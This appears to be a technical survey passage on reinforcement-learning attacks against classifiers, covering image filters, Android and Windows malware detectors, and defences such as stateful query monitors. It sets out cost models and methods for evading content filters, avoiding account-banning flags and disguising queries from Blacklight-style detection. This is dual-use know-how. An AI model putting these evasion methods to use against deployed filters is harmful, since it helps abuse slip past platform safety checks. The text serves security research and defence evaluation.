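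As in the payment example, an attacker has to use a policy often enough to recover the cost of training it. Suppose training takes $T$ queries and the trained policy then needs $r$ queries per input. An attacker without a policy starts a fresh search for every input and needs $s$ queries each time. For $n$ inputs, training is cheaper if

$$T + nr < ns$$

If $r$ is smaller than $s$, this means

$$n > \frac{T}{s-r}$$

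With $T = 200{,}000$, $s = 500$ and $r = 100$, the policy saves 400 queries per input, so training breaks even at 500 inputs. An attacker who wants to get a single image past a filter needs far fewer queries to run a search than to train a policy. A criminal group that disguises thousands of files a month has good reason to train one, provided that the operator doesn't retrain the target before the group has used the policy on enough files to break even.

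The formula applies when both methods succeed equally often. If they don't, and the attacker can move on to another input after a failure, $s$ and $r$ should be the numbers of queries per success. For example, if the fresh search always succeeds and the policy succeeds on 40% of inputs, the policy needs $100/0.4 = 250$ queries per success, and the attacker breaks even after 800 successes.

In practice, training can take far fewer than 200,000 queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used RL to tune two existing attacks on image classifiers, BAGS and HSJA, and list training budgets of 25,000 to 100,000 queries for BAGS and 5,000 to 50,000 for HSJA. On CIFAR-10, with no defence that monitors queries, standard BAGS produced images at an average distance of 7.26 from the originals after 5,000 queries, while the tuned version reached 1.26 after 1,000. Tuning therefore saved more than 4,000 queries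 per image, so attacking 25 images would save more queries than a 100,000-query training run uses.

HSJA gained much less from tuning. After 1,000 queries, the standard version had an average distance of 3.42 and the tuned version 3.14. A rough interpolation between the published figures suggests that tuning saves about 140 queries per image, so an attacker would need around 355 images to recover the 50,000 queries of a training run. Failed training runs also count towards $T$. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried up to 30 combinations of settings and rewards in each scenario, and an attacker who needed 30 full-length runs for BAGS would break even within 750 images instead of 25.

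When training runs on a surrogate, $T$ no longer consists of queries to the target, and the two kinds of query can have very different prices. If training costs $C$ in total, each query to the target costs $c$, and the transferred policy needs $r'$ queries per input, training pays after

$$n > \frac{C}{c\,(s-r')}$$

Suppose a query costs 10 cents on the target and 0.1 cents on the surrogate. Training with 200,000 queries then costs 20,000 dollars on the target and 200 dollars on the surrogate. The policy trained on the surrogate fits the target less well, so suppose it needs $r' = 200$ queries per input instead of 100. A fresh search needs 500, so the policy still saves 30 dollars per input. The attacker recovers the 200 dollars after seven inputs, but needs more inputs to recover the cost of building the surrogate. If the surrogate is so different from the target that $r'$ exceeds 500, the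 policy costs more per input than a fresh search, and the attacker never recovers the training cost.

### Queries that can cost an account

So far every query to the target has had the same price. This is reasonable for an attacker who pays a fixed fee per query, but many filters exist to catch prohibited content, and their operators punish people who submit it. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the target classifies it as bad, whatever it really contains. They give the cost of an attack as

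$$\text{cost} = c_0\,Q_{\text{total}} + c_{\text{flagged}}\,Q_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the flagged ones, $c_0$ is the basic price of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flag. For an attack on a social network, that extra cost might be a suspended account.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure because their designers tried to reduce only the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier gave it the image's original class. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. RayS, which used the fewest queries in total, needed a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged.

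Many of these queries go into locating the boundary between images the target accepts and images it flags. Suppose there are 1,000 steps between an accepted image and a flagged one. The usual method, binary search, repeatedly halves the interval and finds the boundary in about ten queries, roughly half of them flagged. An attacker can instead start at the accepted image and advance one step at a time, which may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Advancing about 32 steps at a time until an image is flagged, then searching the last interval one step at a time, takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

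In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach the same median size of change that the modified version reached with 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The modified attack makes 86 more queries but avoids 93 flags, so it is cheaper even if a flag costs only about as much as an ordinary query.

A flag probably costs far more than that. Meta's 2023 rules banned users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload up to 1,000 photos to a single album. From these and similar rules at Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. If an attacker abandons each account after seven flags, the modified attack uses about 12 accounts per image and the ordinary one about 25. These figures are calculations, because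 the commercial detector did not penalize flagged images.

Avoiding flags isn't always worthwhile. Among attacks that measure the size of a change by its Euclidean length rather than by the largest change to any pixel, the versions most careful to avoid flags made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) therefore adapts attacks to the relative costs of flags and queries instead of always minimising flags.

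The same accounting applies to a trained attacker. Replacing the query counts in the break-even formula with costs gives

$$n > \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{search}} - C_{\text{policy}}}$$

where $C_{\text{search}}$ and $C_{\text{policy}}$ are costs per input. In the example with 200,000 training queries, suppose that half of all queries are flagged and every seven flags cost an account. If the share of flags is the same in training and use, the break-even point stays at 500 inputs. But the attacker must get through about 14,300 accounts before it has a trained policy, and probably more, because an untrained attacker fails most of the time. Few outsiders could afford this, or do it unnoticed. A threat model that allows so many queries to a live, monitored filter describes the filter's owner better than an outside attacker, who would have a strong reason to train on a surrogate and to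 include the price of a flag in the reward.

### Defences that remember queries

An operator can also look for signs of a search in the sequence of queries, even if no single query looks suspicious. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a stateful defence, which stores earlier queries to detect the process of generating an attack. An ordinary classifier treats each input separately.

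*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts of such a defence. A feature extractor $H$ turns each query into a compact description, and a store $Q$ holds the descriptions of earlier queries. The defence acts on a new query $x$ if it is too similar to any of them:

$$\max_{q \in Q}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(H(x),\, q\big) > \tau$$

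The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$. The defence may reject the query or ban the account. Searches tend to trigger the rule because each query is usually a small variation on the last.

*Blacklight* (2020) identifies two weaknesses in the original design. Its similarity model was so hard to train that the researchers had only used it on small datasets. Comparing queries also took a lot of computation, so the defence cleared its memory after each detection, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight instead computes short fingerprints, called hashes, from overlapping sections of each query and looks for matches. It ignores who sent the query, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't help.

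Ordinary users can also send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which a similarity rule may mistake for an attack. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but blocks more of these users.

A stateful defence can also work for malware, at least against a simple attacker. In the tests of *MalProtect* (2023), an attack that changed randomly chosen features evaded ordinary detectors more than 70% of the time on average. The evasion rate was still over 60% in most cases with earlier stateful defences, but at most about 18% with MalProtect. Because the attack was random and did not try to avoid the defence, these tests show little about an attacker that learns.

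Attackers can hide that their queries are related. Chen and colleagues presented their defence together with query blinding, a class of attacks designed to bypass it, for example by rotating or shifting the image between queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) introduced a more general method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). An attacker using OARS sends initial queries to learn what the defence rejects, then chooses later ones that stay below the threshold and still help the search. Adding OARS to existing attacks raised their success rate against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

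A stateful defence depends on a record of related queries. An attacker that has trained its policy elsewhere and needs only one or two submissions per input leaves very little of that record, so it may not need to disguise its queries.

### The Adversarial Markov Game

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues put the attacker, the stateful defence and the ordinary users into a single model, which they call an Adversarial Markov Game:

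$$\big(\{\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{A}\},\; S,\; (O^{\mathcal{D}}, O^{\mathcal{A}}),\; (A^{\mathcal{D}}, A^{\mathcal{A}}),\; T,\; (r^{\mathcal{D}}, r^{\mathcal{A}}),\; \gamma\big)$$

The defender $\mathcal{D}$ and the attacker $\mathcal{A}$ play a game similar to the two-player Markov game of Gleave and colleagues, but they take turns, and each sees only part of the state $S$ through its observations $O$. Ordinary users' queries arrive at random, and the defender sees what each query contains but not who sent it.

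Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use this model to argue that a classifier under a query attack needs an active defence, which sometimes withholds or changes answers. HSJA finds the classifier's boundary, estimates its direction from the answers to nearby queries, and moves along it towards the original image. These steps converge if the answers are always truthful. The operator can't retrain the classifier during an attack and can only change its answers. Since a harmless user might submit the same image as an attacker, the defence also needs the history of queries to decide when to answer truthfully.

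The argument is persuasive about HSJA given unlimited queries, except that HSJA is only guaranteed to converge to a point where it can make no further local progress. That point may not be close enough to the original image to count as a success. A query limit can also stop the attack before it succeeds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, standard HSJA succeeded against an adversarially trained model in only 30% of cases with no active defence, and the RL-tuned version in 34%. On CIFAR-10, both succeeded in every case, even against an adversarially trained model.

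An active defence is not enough either. If it follows a fixed rule, it becomes part of the attacker's MDP, and the attacker can learn to avoid it by rewarding itself for each query that escapes detection. The defender can then train against the new attack in the same way.

In the experiments, RL controls the settings of the two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA. BAGS walks randomly along the boundary, and its agent sets the lengths of the sideways steps and the steps towards the original image, as well as two parameters that bias the random directions. For HSJA, the agent sets the radius and number of queries for estimating the boundary's direction, and the length of the jump that follows. When a defence resists these changes, the agent also sets how often and how strongly to transform the queries, such as by rotating, cropping, shifting or brightening the image.

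The defence also learns. A neural network maps images to points so that an image and its transformed versions lie close together. The defending agent sets the radius of a sphere around the last query it judged to be part of an attack. If a new query falls inside the sphere, the system returns the second most likely class. The attacker gets a plausible wrong answer instead of a rejection, which would reveal that the defence had detected the query.

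The researchers tested these combinations on 100 attacks, with budgets of up to 5,000 queries. Each attack had to make the classifier assign a particular wrong class, with a change no larger than 3 in Euclidean length. The average distance at the start was about 20. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 for a model without adversarial training:

| Attack | Active defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
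| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| RL-tuned | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| RL-tuned | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| OARS | Learned, trained on other attacks | 0% | 50% |
| OARS | Learned, retrained against OARS | 0% | 5% |
| RL-tuned | Learned, then fixed | 30% | 2% |
| RL-tuned | Both sides learning, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% |

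Blacklight limited standard attacks to success rates of 0% and 15%, but it did little to protect the model against attacks that RL had tuned while Blacklight was running. The learned defence protected the model much better, though HSJA still succeeded in up to 23% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 36% on MNIST when the attacker and defender learned at the same time.

The comparison with OARS is less clear than it looks in the table. OARS normally learns from rejections, but the test environment returned none, so in this test it treated any answer other than the class it wanted as a rejection. This may explain part of the difference between its 50% here and the near-total success that Feng reported. OARS also uses 200 extra queries per image to learn, while the RL-tuned attack uses thousands in advance that don't count towards the 5,000. For a handful of images, OARS could need fewer queries in total,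 even with its lower success rate. On MNIST, the advantage of RL over OARS against Blacklight was also smaller, at 17% to 0% for BAGS and 52% to 46% for HSJA.

The learned defence had a small effect on ordinary users. In the main tests, where half the queries were harmless, accuracy on harmless images stayed within about half a percentage point of the undefended model's 91.69%. With no attacks, which is closer to normal traffic for most systems, it fell to between 90.5% and 91.0%.

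Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences are necessary but not sufficient, and that tests should let both attacks and defences adapt. The case for adaptive testing is strong within image classification, since attacks that adapted to Blacklight evaded it so often on CIFAR-10. However, all the experiments used small images and one attack at a time, and the attacks relied on changing an image without changing what it shows. A rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so an attacker can easily make related queries look different. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues expect the method to extend to malware, bots and network intrusion, but attackers there would first have to find equally easy ways to disguise queries without breaking the attack.

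## Image classifiers

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used RL to adjust existing attacks. RL's benefit is less clear when the agent itself has to choose how to change the image, because strong attacks on image classifiers already exist that need no training. With white-box access, an attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while staying within the permitted distance of the original. With score-based access, it can use Square Attack, which tries coloured squares at random positions and keeps the ones that help. Both start from scratch on every image. An RL-trained attacker has to outperform them by enough to justify its training.

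### Learning from one image to the next

Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, trained an attacker with score-based access. Its state is

$$s_t = \big(x_t,\; y,\; Z(x_t)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current image, $y$ the correct label and $Z(x_t)$ the target's class probabilities. Each action selects five of the image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each by at most 0.05 and costs one query. The episode ends when the target misclassifies the image or the agent runs out of steps.

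The researchers tried two rewards, both based on $f(x, y) = \log\,[Z(x)]_y$, the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the correct label. Max Loss rewards the agent for lowering it:

$$R_{\text{Max Loss}} = f(x_t, y) - f(x_{t+1}, y)$$

If a change doesn't lower $f$, the environment discards it and the reward is zero. The altered image also has to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.3 from the original $x_0$. Min Norm has no such limit and instead makes distance part of the reward:

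$$R_{\text{Min Norm}} = f(x_t, y) - f(x_{t+1}, y) + c\,\big(\|x_t - x_0\|_2 - \|x_{t+1} - x_0\|_2\big)$$

One formula in the paper applies the weight $c$ to the change in $f$ instead, but the version given here fits the rule for keeping changes and the experiments, in which a larger $c$ led to smaller distortions.

Domico and colleagues trained the agents with PPO for 1,200 policy updates. The targets were two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG-16) and a transformer (ViT-B/16), each on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. During training, Max Loss's success rate rose by an average of 13.2% against VGG-16, 9.3% against ResNet-50 and 8.7% against ViT-B/16. Its queries per successful attack fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN. Min Norm improved less. Its success rate rose by 5.1% to 9.7%, and it needed fewer queries only against VGG-16.

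The paper is unclear on whether the 13.2% increase is relative or in percentage points. On the training images, the trained Max Loss agents succeeded against VGG-16 in 64% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 59% on SVHN. This implies that the untrained agents succeeded on average in roughly 54% of cases if the increase is relative, or 48% if it is in percentage points. Either way, most of the success came before any learning. Because the environment discards unhelpful changes, even an agent that acts at random carries out a random search, which training then improves.

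The researchers then compared the trained agents with other attacks on images the agents had not seen. The table gives success rates and average queries per successful attack, with Min Norm's average distances in brackets. Max Loss and Square Attack each had a distance limit of 0.3.

| Target | Max Loss | Min Norm | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155 (0.35) | 53%, 335 |
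| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103 (0.29) | 61%, 350 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148 (0.12) | 31%, 344 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249 (0.36) | 48%, 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186 (0.42) | 48%, 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192 (0.18) | 29%, 262 |

The agents' success rates on new images were within four percentage points of those on the training images, so what they learned carries over. Their advantage over Square Attack is less certain. Domico and colleagues report up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries, for Min Norm against VGG-16 on SVHN. The 17% is in percentage points (65% against 48%), while the 31% is relative. Min Norm also made larger changes to the images than Square Attack did, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.30. Max Loss, which had the same limit on the size of changes as Square Attack, was 12 points ahead on that target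 and used 7% fewer queries. It was ahead by an average of three points across all six targets, but behind on two of them.

Averaging queries over successful attacks can also make an agent look efficient when it succeeds only on easy images. Min Norm averaged 148 queries against ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 but succeeded in only 17% of cases. The other two baselines, Bandits and HSJA, did worse than Square Attack on every target. HSJA uses only labels, so its results are better evidence of the value of access to probabilities than of the value of RL.

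None of these figures includes the training queries, and Domico and colleagues give no total for them. As a low guess, suppose that each of the 1,200 updates used only as many queries as one successful attack, about 265 for Max Loss against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Training would then take 318,000 queries. The trained agent uses 91 fewer queries per success than Square Attack, its largest advantage under the same distance limit, so by the break-even formula the attacker would need about 3,500 successes to make up for the training queries. This estimate ignores successes during training and queries used in failed attacks. Domico and colleagues suggest that a real attacker would train slowly or on a surrogate to avoid detection, but they tested neither.

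### Training afresh on every image

The RIBA attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* trains a new agent for each image and discards it as soon as the target misclassifies that image, so there is no separate training phase. Each episode lasts one step, in which the agent proposes a change to the whole image. The reward is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this reward. After every query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the agent 120 times, so most of the learning uses the critic's predictions and requires no additional queries.

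RIBA and Square Attack both succeeded on at least 99% of images against ordinary classifiers, so the comparison comes down to queries:

| Target | Square Attack, mean / median | RIBA, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

RIBA was clearly better than Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where its median query count was 25% lower. But the researchers had tuned RIBA's settings on that same classifier, and the counts exclude the queries used for tuning. On ImageNet the results were mixed. RIBA did best there on the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, averaging 2,069 queries compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. The design of the reward mattered more than the choice between the two attacks. Without the logarithms in the reward, RIBA's average on CIFAR-10 rose from 107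 queries to 579.

The researchers also ran RIBA on 100 images against an adversarially trained classifier. It succeeded on 18%, the same share as PGD with access to the gradients, and its successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average. Hiding the gradients therefore gave that classifier little extra protection. It is unclear whether RL was necessary, because the researchers did not run Square Attack on the same classifier.

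RIBA retains nothing from one image to the next, so the thousandth image takes an attacker about as much effort as the first. In that respect, RIBA is closer to Square Attack than to the agents of Domico and colleagues.

RLAB, a 2023 attack by Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, does keep its policy. It divides the image into small patches and measures how much the target's confidence changes when noise is added to each one. The agent then decides how many patches to add noise to and how many to restore. *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* reports a 100% success rate on ImageNet and an average of 169 queries against ResNet-50, compared with 401 for Square Attack.

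RLAB's reported query counts give a reduction of 58%, although the abstract says 42%. A bigger problem is how the queries are counted. RLAB tests every patch at every step, and an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 12,544 patches of two by two. If each test counted as a query, a single step would exceed the limit of 3,500 queries per image. The average of 169 apparently leaves these tests out, so it can't support a claim that RLAB needs fewer queries than Square Attack. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, a later paper by the same group, extends RLAB to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label and to other kinds of distortion.

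### Targets that return random scores

All these attacks use the target's probabilities, so an operator might try to stop them by returning false ones. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* tests this defence on German traffic sign classifiers. A PPO agent changes one pixel at a time, up to 32 pixels per image. The defence returns the predicted label with its true confidence but replaces the probabilities of all other classes with random numbers. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the label alone, the label with its confidence, or all the true probabilities.

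The noise slowed the attacker at first, but after about a day of training, the success rates for each classifier were within one or two percentage points of each other across the four conditions. They were about 74% for ResNet18, 83% for DenseNet121 and 73% for MobileNetV2. These rates cover all of training, including the early failures, and the researchers did not test the finished agents on new images.

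For a few classes of sign, the agent that received noise did best. The gap was widest for one class with MobileNetV2, where its success rate was up to 30% above that of the label-only agent, which receives just the label and its confidence. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to exploit the randomness. This is doubtful, because the random numbers contain no information about the image. The noise may have led the agent to try a wider range of changes, or the difference may be due to chance. The agent with noise did best by at least 1% in only 7 of the 129 combinations of class and classifier, and the researchers used one fixed set of random seeds.

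The finding that the defence failed is better supported and easier to explain. The agent's reward depended only on whether the label was wrong, and the defence never changed the label. A defence that sometimes returns a false label would interfere with the reward directly, but this experiment does not establish how well it would work.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to train the target instead of the attacker. The classifier chooses a label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. During training, it chooses a label at random half the time. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 under several attacks. APGD-CE is a stronger variant of PGD from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

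| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary, adversarially trained | RL | RL, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| PGD, Euclidean limit of 7 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| PGD, limit of 8/255 per pixel value | 13.4% | 25.1% | 15.8% | 38.5% |
| APGD-CE | 15.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 32.4% |
| Images made to fool the ordinary classifier | 5.8% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 30.9% |

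RL training alone greatly raised accuracy against one version of PGD but barely raised it against other attacks. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the RL-trained classifier's gradients, which are smaller and often reverse direction from one step to the next, so PGD fails to make progress. They acknowledge that images that fool the classifier still exist and are only harder to find by following gradients.

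Their own measurements show how misleading the high figure is. An attack that changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by at most 16/255 can move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 3.48$$

This attack reduced the RL-trained classifier's accuracy to 4.2%. PGD with a Euclidean limit of 3.5 reduced it only to 65.5%, even though that limit permits all of the same images. PGD therefore failed to find most of the successful images the limit allowed, and the classifier's true accuracy under that limit is at most about 4%.

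The combination of RL and adversarial training did better, and on CIFAR-10 it kept its advantage under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training under APGD-CE (18.0% versus 19.0%). RL training took about 300 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 for ordinary training.

Disrupting the target's gradients gave little protection against Square Attack. It should also give little protection against a black-box attacker trained by RL, because such an attacker never uses those gradients, but Zou and colleagues did not test one.

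### When to include an RL-trained attacker

The five studies leave different gaps in their comparisons:

| Study | Attacks it ran | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Domico and colleagues | Two RL agents, Square Attack, HSJA, Bandits | Gradient attacks; any defended target |
| RIBA | RIBA, Square Attack, SimBA (another random search); PGD and a simpler gradient attack on the adversarially trained classifier | Square Attack and AutoAttack on the adversarially trained classifier |
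| RLAB | RLAB, with a range of black-box attacks for comparison | Gradient attacks; any defended target |
| *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* | One RL agent with four levels of information | Square Attack; gradient attacks |
| Zou and colleagues | PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack, transferred images | RL-trained attackers; attacks designed for RL-trained classifiers |

None of these papers shows an RL-trained attacker finding failures that a well-chosen combination of gradient attacks and random search would miss. An owner who only wants to know whether a classifier can fail should therefore start with those two methods, which require fewer resources and no training. The owner should run both, because a classifier like the one Zou and colleagues trained can look robust to PGD and still fail under Square Attack.

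An RL-trained attacker belongs in the threat model when an adversary with only restricted access wants to alter many images and the target stays the same long enough to make the training worthwhile. Domico and colleagues give the example of a group that repeatedly evades a facial recognition system.

The case is stronger if the operator also monitors queries. Domico and colleagues' agents send hundreds of slightly different versions of the same image, which is the pattern Blacklight is designed to detect, and none of the five studies tested its attacks against such a defence. RL gave Tsingenopoulos and colleagues a far larger gain against Blacklight than any reported over Square Attack on an unmonitored classifier.

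## Malware, fraud and intrusion detectors

RL has less competition from gradient attacks when the target model detects malicious programs, fraudulent payments or hostile network traffic. Gradient attacks suit images because an attacker can change every pixel slightly without changing what the picture shows. To alter a program, the attacker has to choose among whole edits, such as adding a function or renaming a section, and a gradient does not translate directly into one. A careless edit may also leave a file that no longer runs.

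### Editing the program or its features

Malware classifiers usually take as input a list of features $x = \varphi(z)$ that other software extracts from the program $z$. In Drebin, a widely used feature set for Android apps, each feature is 1 if the app has a certain property, such as a permission or a call to a particular system function, and 0 if it doesn't.

A feature-space attack changes this list directly. Suppose a gradient attack finds that the list $x + \delta$ would pass as benign. To make use of this, the attacker needs a program $z'$ that does the same damage as $z$ and satisfies

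$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta$$

Finding such a program is called the inverse mapping problem, and it may have no solution. McFadden and colleagues explain in their paper on REPLICANT that changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding real code, while changing one from 1 to 0 may mean removing the code that does the harm. The attacker also can't invert $\varphi$, because $\varphi$ discards information about the program.

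A problem-space attack edits the program itself, before features are extracted from it. McFadden and colleagues adopt four conditions for such attacks from Pierazzi and colleagues. The attacker must be able to make the edits in practice, the malicious behaviour must survive, the program must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edits must survive any cleaning before feature extraction.

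RL suits this setting because an agent needs only a list of permitted edits and a response from the detector, but simpler searches can use the same information. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier genetic algorithm that used the detectors' scores to disguise all 500 of its malicious PDF files. Another attack on PDF detectors used only their labels and succeeded on every test file by making small, successive improvements, though it needed a second program to check that the malicious behaviour had survived. RL adds a policy that the attacker can reuse on new files.

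### The Windows agent

Anderson and colleagues presented their agent as a new direction in evasion research. They released its environment in the format of OpenAI Gym, a standard RL interface, so that other researchers could substitute their own detectors, malware and agents. The agent attacked a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained the model on 100,000 programs and set its threshold so that it caught about 90% of malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files.

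The table compares the trained agent with random edits on all four malware collections. The last column gives the median number of antivirus engines, out of 65 on the file-scanning service VirusTotal, that detected a file before and after the edits.

| Collection | Evasion rate, agent / random | Median edits per success, agent / random | Engines detecting the file, agent / random |
|---|---|---|---|
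| General malware | 24% / 23% | 2 / 2 | 54 to 26 / 54 to 16 |
| Ransomware | 12% / 9% | 1 / 1.5 | 52.5 to 16.5 / 44.5 to 9.5 |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% / 9% | 4 / 5.5 | 57 to 25 / 56.5 to 20 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% / 18% | 1.5 / 2.5 | 49 to 18 / 49 to 21 |

With at most 200 test files per collection, a difference of one percentage point is about two files. The three-point difference on ransomware is roughly one standard error if the two results are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent needed fewer edits in three of the four collections, but on VirusTotal, random edits left fewer engines detecting the file in three of the four. The agent had trained against a different model, so there was little reason to expect its choices to work especially well on commercial scanners.

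The design of the actions may explain why learning helped so little. To keep the list of actions short, Anderson and colleagues randomized the details of most edits. The agent could decide to rename a section, for example, but the software picked the new name at random from names found in harmless files. In three collections, the most common successful edit for both the agent and the random policy was compressing the file with the program UPX. If one edit accounts for many of the successes and random choice often finds it within ten tries, the agent can gain little by learning.

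The 33% drop in effectiveness reported after retraining the detector is also modest, since it is a relative fall from 12% to 8% on ransomware, or about eight files.

### When to query and what to change

REPLICANT gives its agent much finer control. The agent picks the exact code fragment to add from a list of 1,739 to 4,804, depending on the feature set. Separate policies, which share the first layers of a neural network, decide when to query the target and which fragment to add.

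The environment removes from the agent's choices any fragments that would add no new feature or conflict with code already in the app, and it prevents the agent from submitting the same version twice. The agent trains for 25,000 episodes against a surrogate, then attacks the target with label-only access and at most twenty queries per app.

McFadden and colleagues used seven detectors: two linear models, a random forest and four neural networks, one of them trained by RL. They trained each detector on three feature sets, with 379, 10,000 and 11,912 features, and on apps from either 2021 or 2022, which gave 42 kinds of model. Any kind could be the surrogate for an attack on any other kind, or on a model of the same kind trained on different apps, which makes $42^2 = 1{,}764$ surrogate-target pairs. The test malware came from the year after the target's training data and included only apps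 that every detector caught in their original form.

REPLICANT was compared on Android malware with random actions, three search attacks, and adapted versions of five learning agents designed for Windows malware (MEME, MAB-Malware, PSP-Mal, MERLIN and AIMED-RL). Among the search attacks, APG adds the fragments that contribute most to a "benign" decision, AdvDroidZero uses a tree search, and EvadeDroid tries random fragments and keeps those that lower the malware score. "Matched" in the table means the surrogate and target had the same design, features and training year.

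| Attack | Success, matched | Success, all pairs | Average queries, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| MEME | 89.8% | 73.2% | 8.5 |
| MAB-Malware | 85.6% | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| PSP-Mal | 63.9% | 59.7% | 11.0 |
| MERLIN | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.3 |
| Random actions | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| AIMED-RL | 58.4% | 56.6% | 12.6 |
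| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |

REPLICANT succeeded most often and used the fewest queries. McFadden and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, and REPLICANT's lead over every other attack across all pairs was statistically significant.

The 78.8% depends heavily on the choice of test apps. On malware from the target's own training year, REPLICANT succeeded in 70.0% of cases and random actions in 46.2%. On malware from three years later, the figures were 95.4% and 87.6%. An outdated detector is therefore easy to evade even without learning. The experiments also calculate how each fragment changes the features instead of rebuilding and running every app. This is reasonable for fragments that only add code, but Anderson and colleagues also expected their edits not to break the files, and some edited files didn't run.

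### How much learning contributes

Random actions succeeded in 59.4% of cases across all pairs, and REPLICANT's learned policy raised that by 19.4 percentage points. A simpler learner can achieve much of that gain. MAB-Malware, a multi-armed bandit that estimates how often each edit helps without considering the particular app, beat random actions by 11.8 points.

Three of the other agents, PSP-Mal, MERLIN and AIMED-RL, did little or no better than random actions. They trained for only 1,000 episodes each, compared with REPLICANT's 25,000, so this doesn't prove that their designs are poor. McFadden and colleagues also used the value-based version of MERLIN, which was the weaker of the two in the original study's test on a commercial antivirus product. REPLICANT's lead over these agents may therefore come partly from longer training. This doesn't affect its lead over random actions, which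 involve no training.

The search attacks AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were designed for a target that returns scores, but the comparison gave them only the surrogate's scores. This is fair for a label-only threat model, but it leaves open how they would compare if the target returned scores. In the matched cases, APG was statistically tied with REPLICANT against both linear models and one neural network, with success rates of about 95% or more. The owner of a linear detector might therefore learn as much from testing with APG, which needs no policy training. Against the detector trained by RL, however, APG succeeded in only 25.2% of cases, compared with 90.2% for REPLICANT.

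Comparisons like these are meaningful only if the attacks share a capability set, the list of edits an attacker may make. Otherwise, an attack with a poor strategy can win because it has better edits to choose from. McFadden and colleagues tested this on matched pairs with one feature set and one training year. REPLICANT succeeded in 76.6% of cases with 662 edits and in 95.5% with the full list of more than 3,000. The longer list alone added 18.9 points, almost as much as learning added over random actions in the main experiment.

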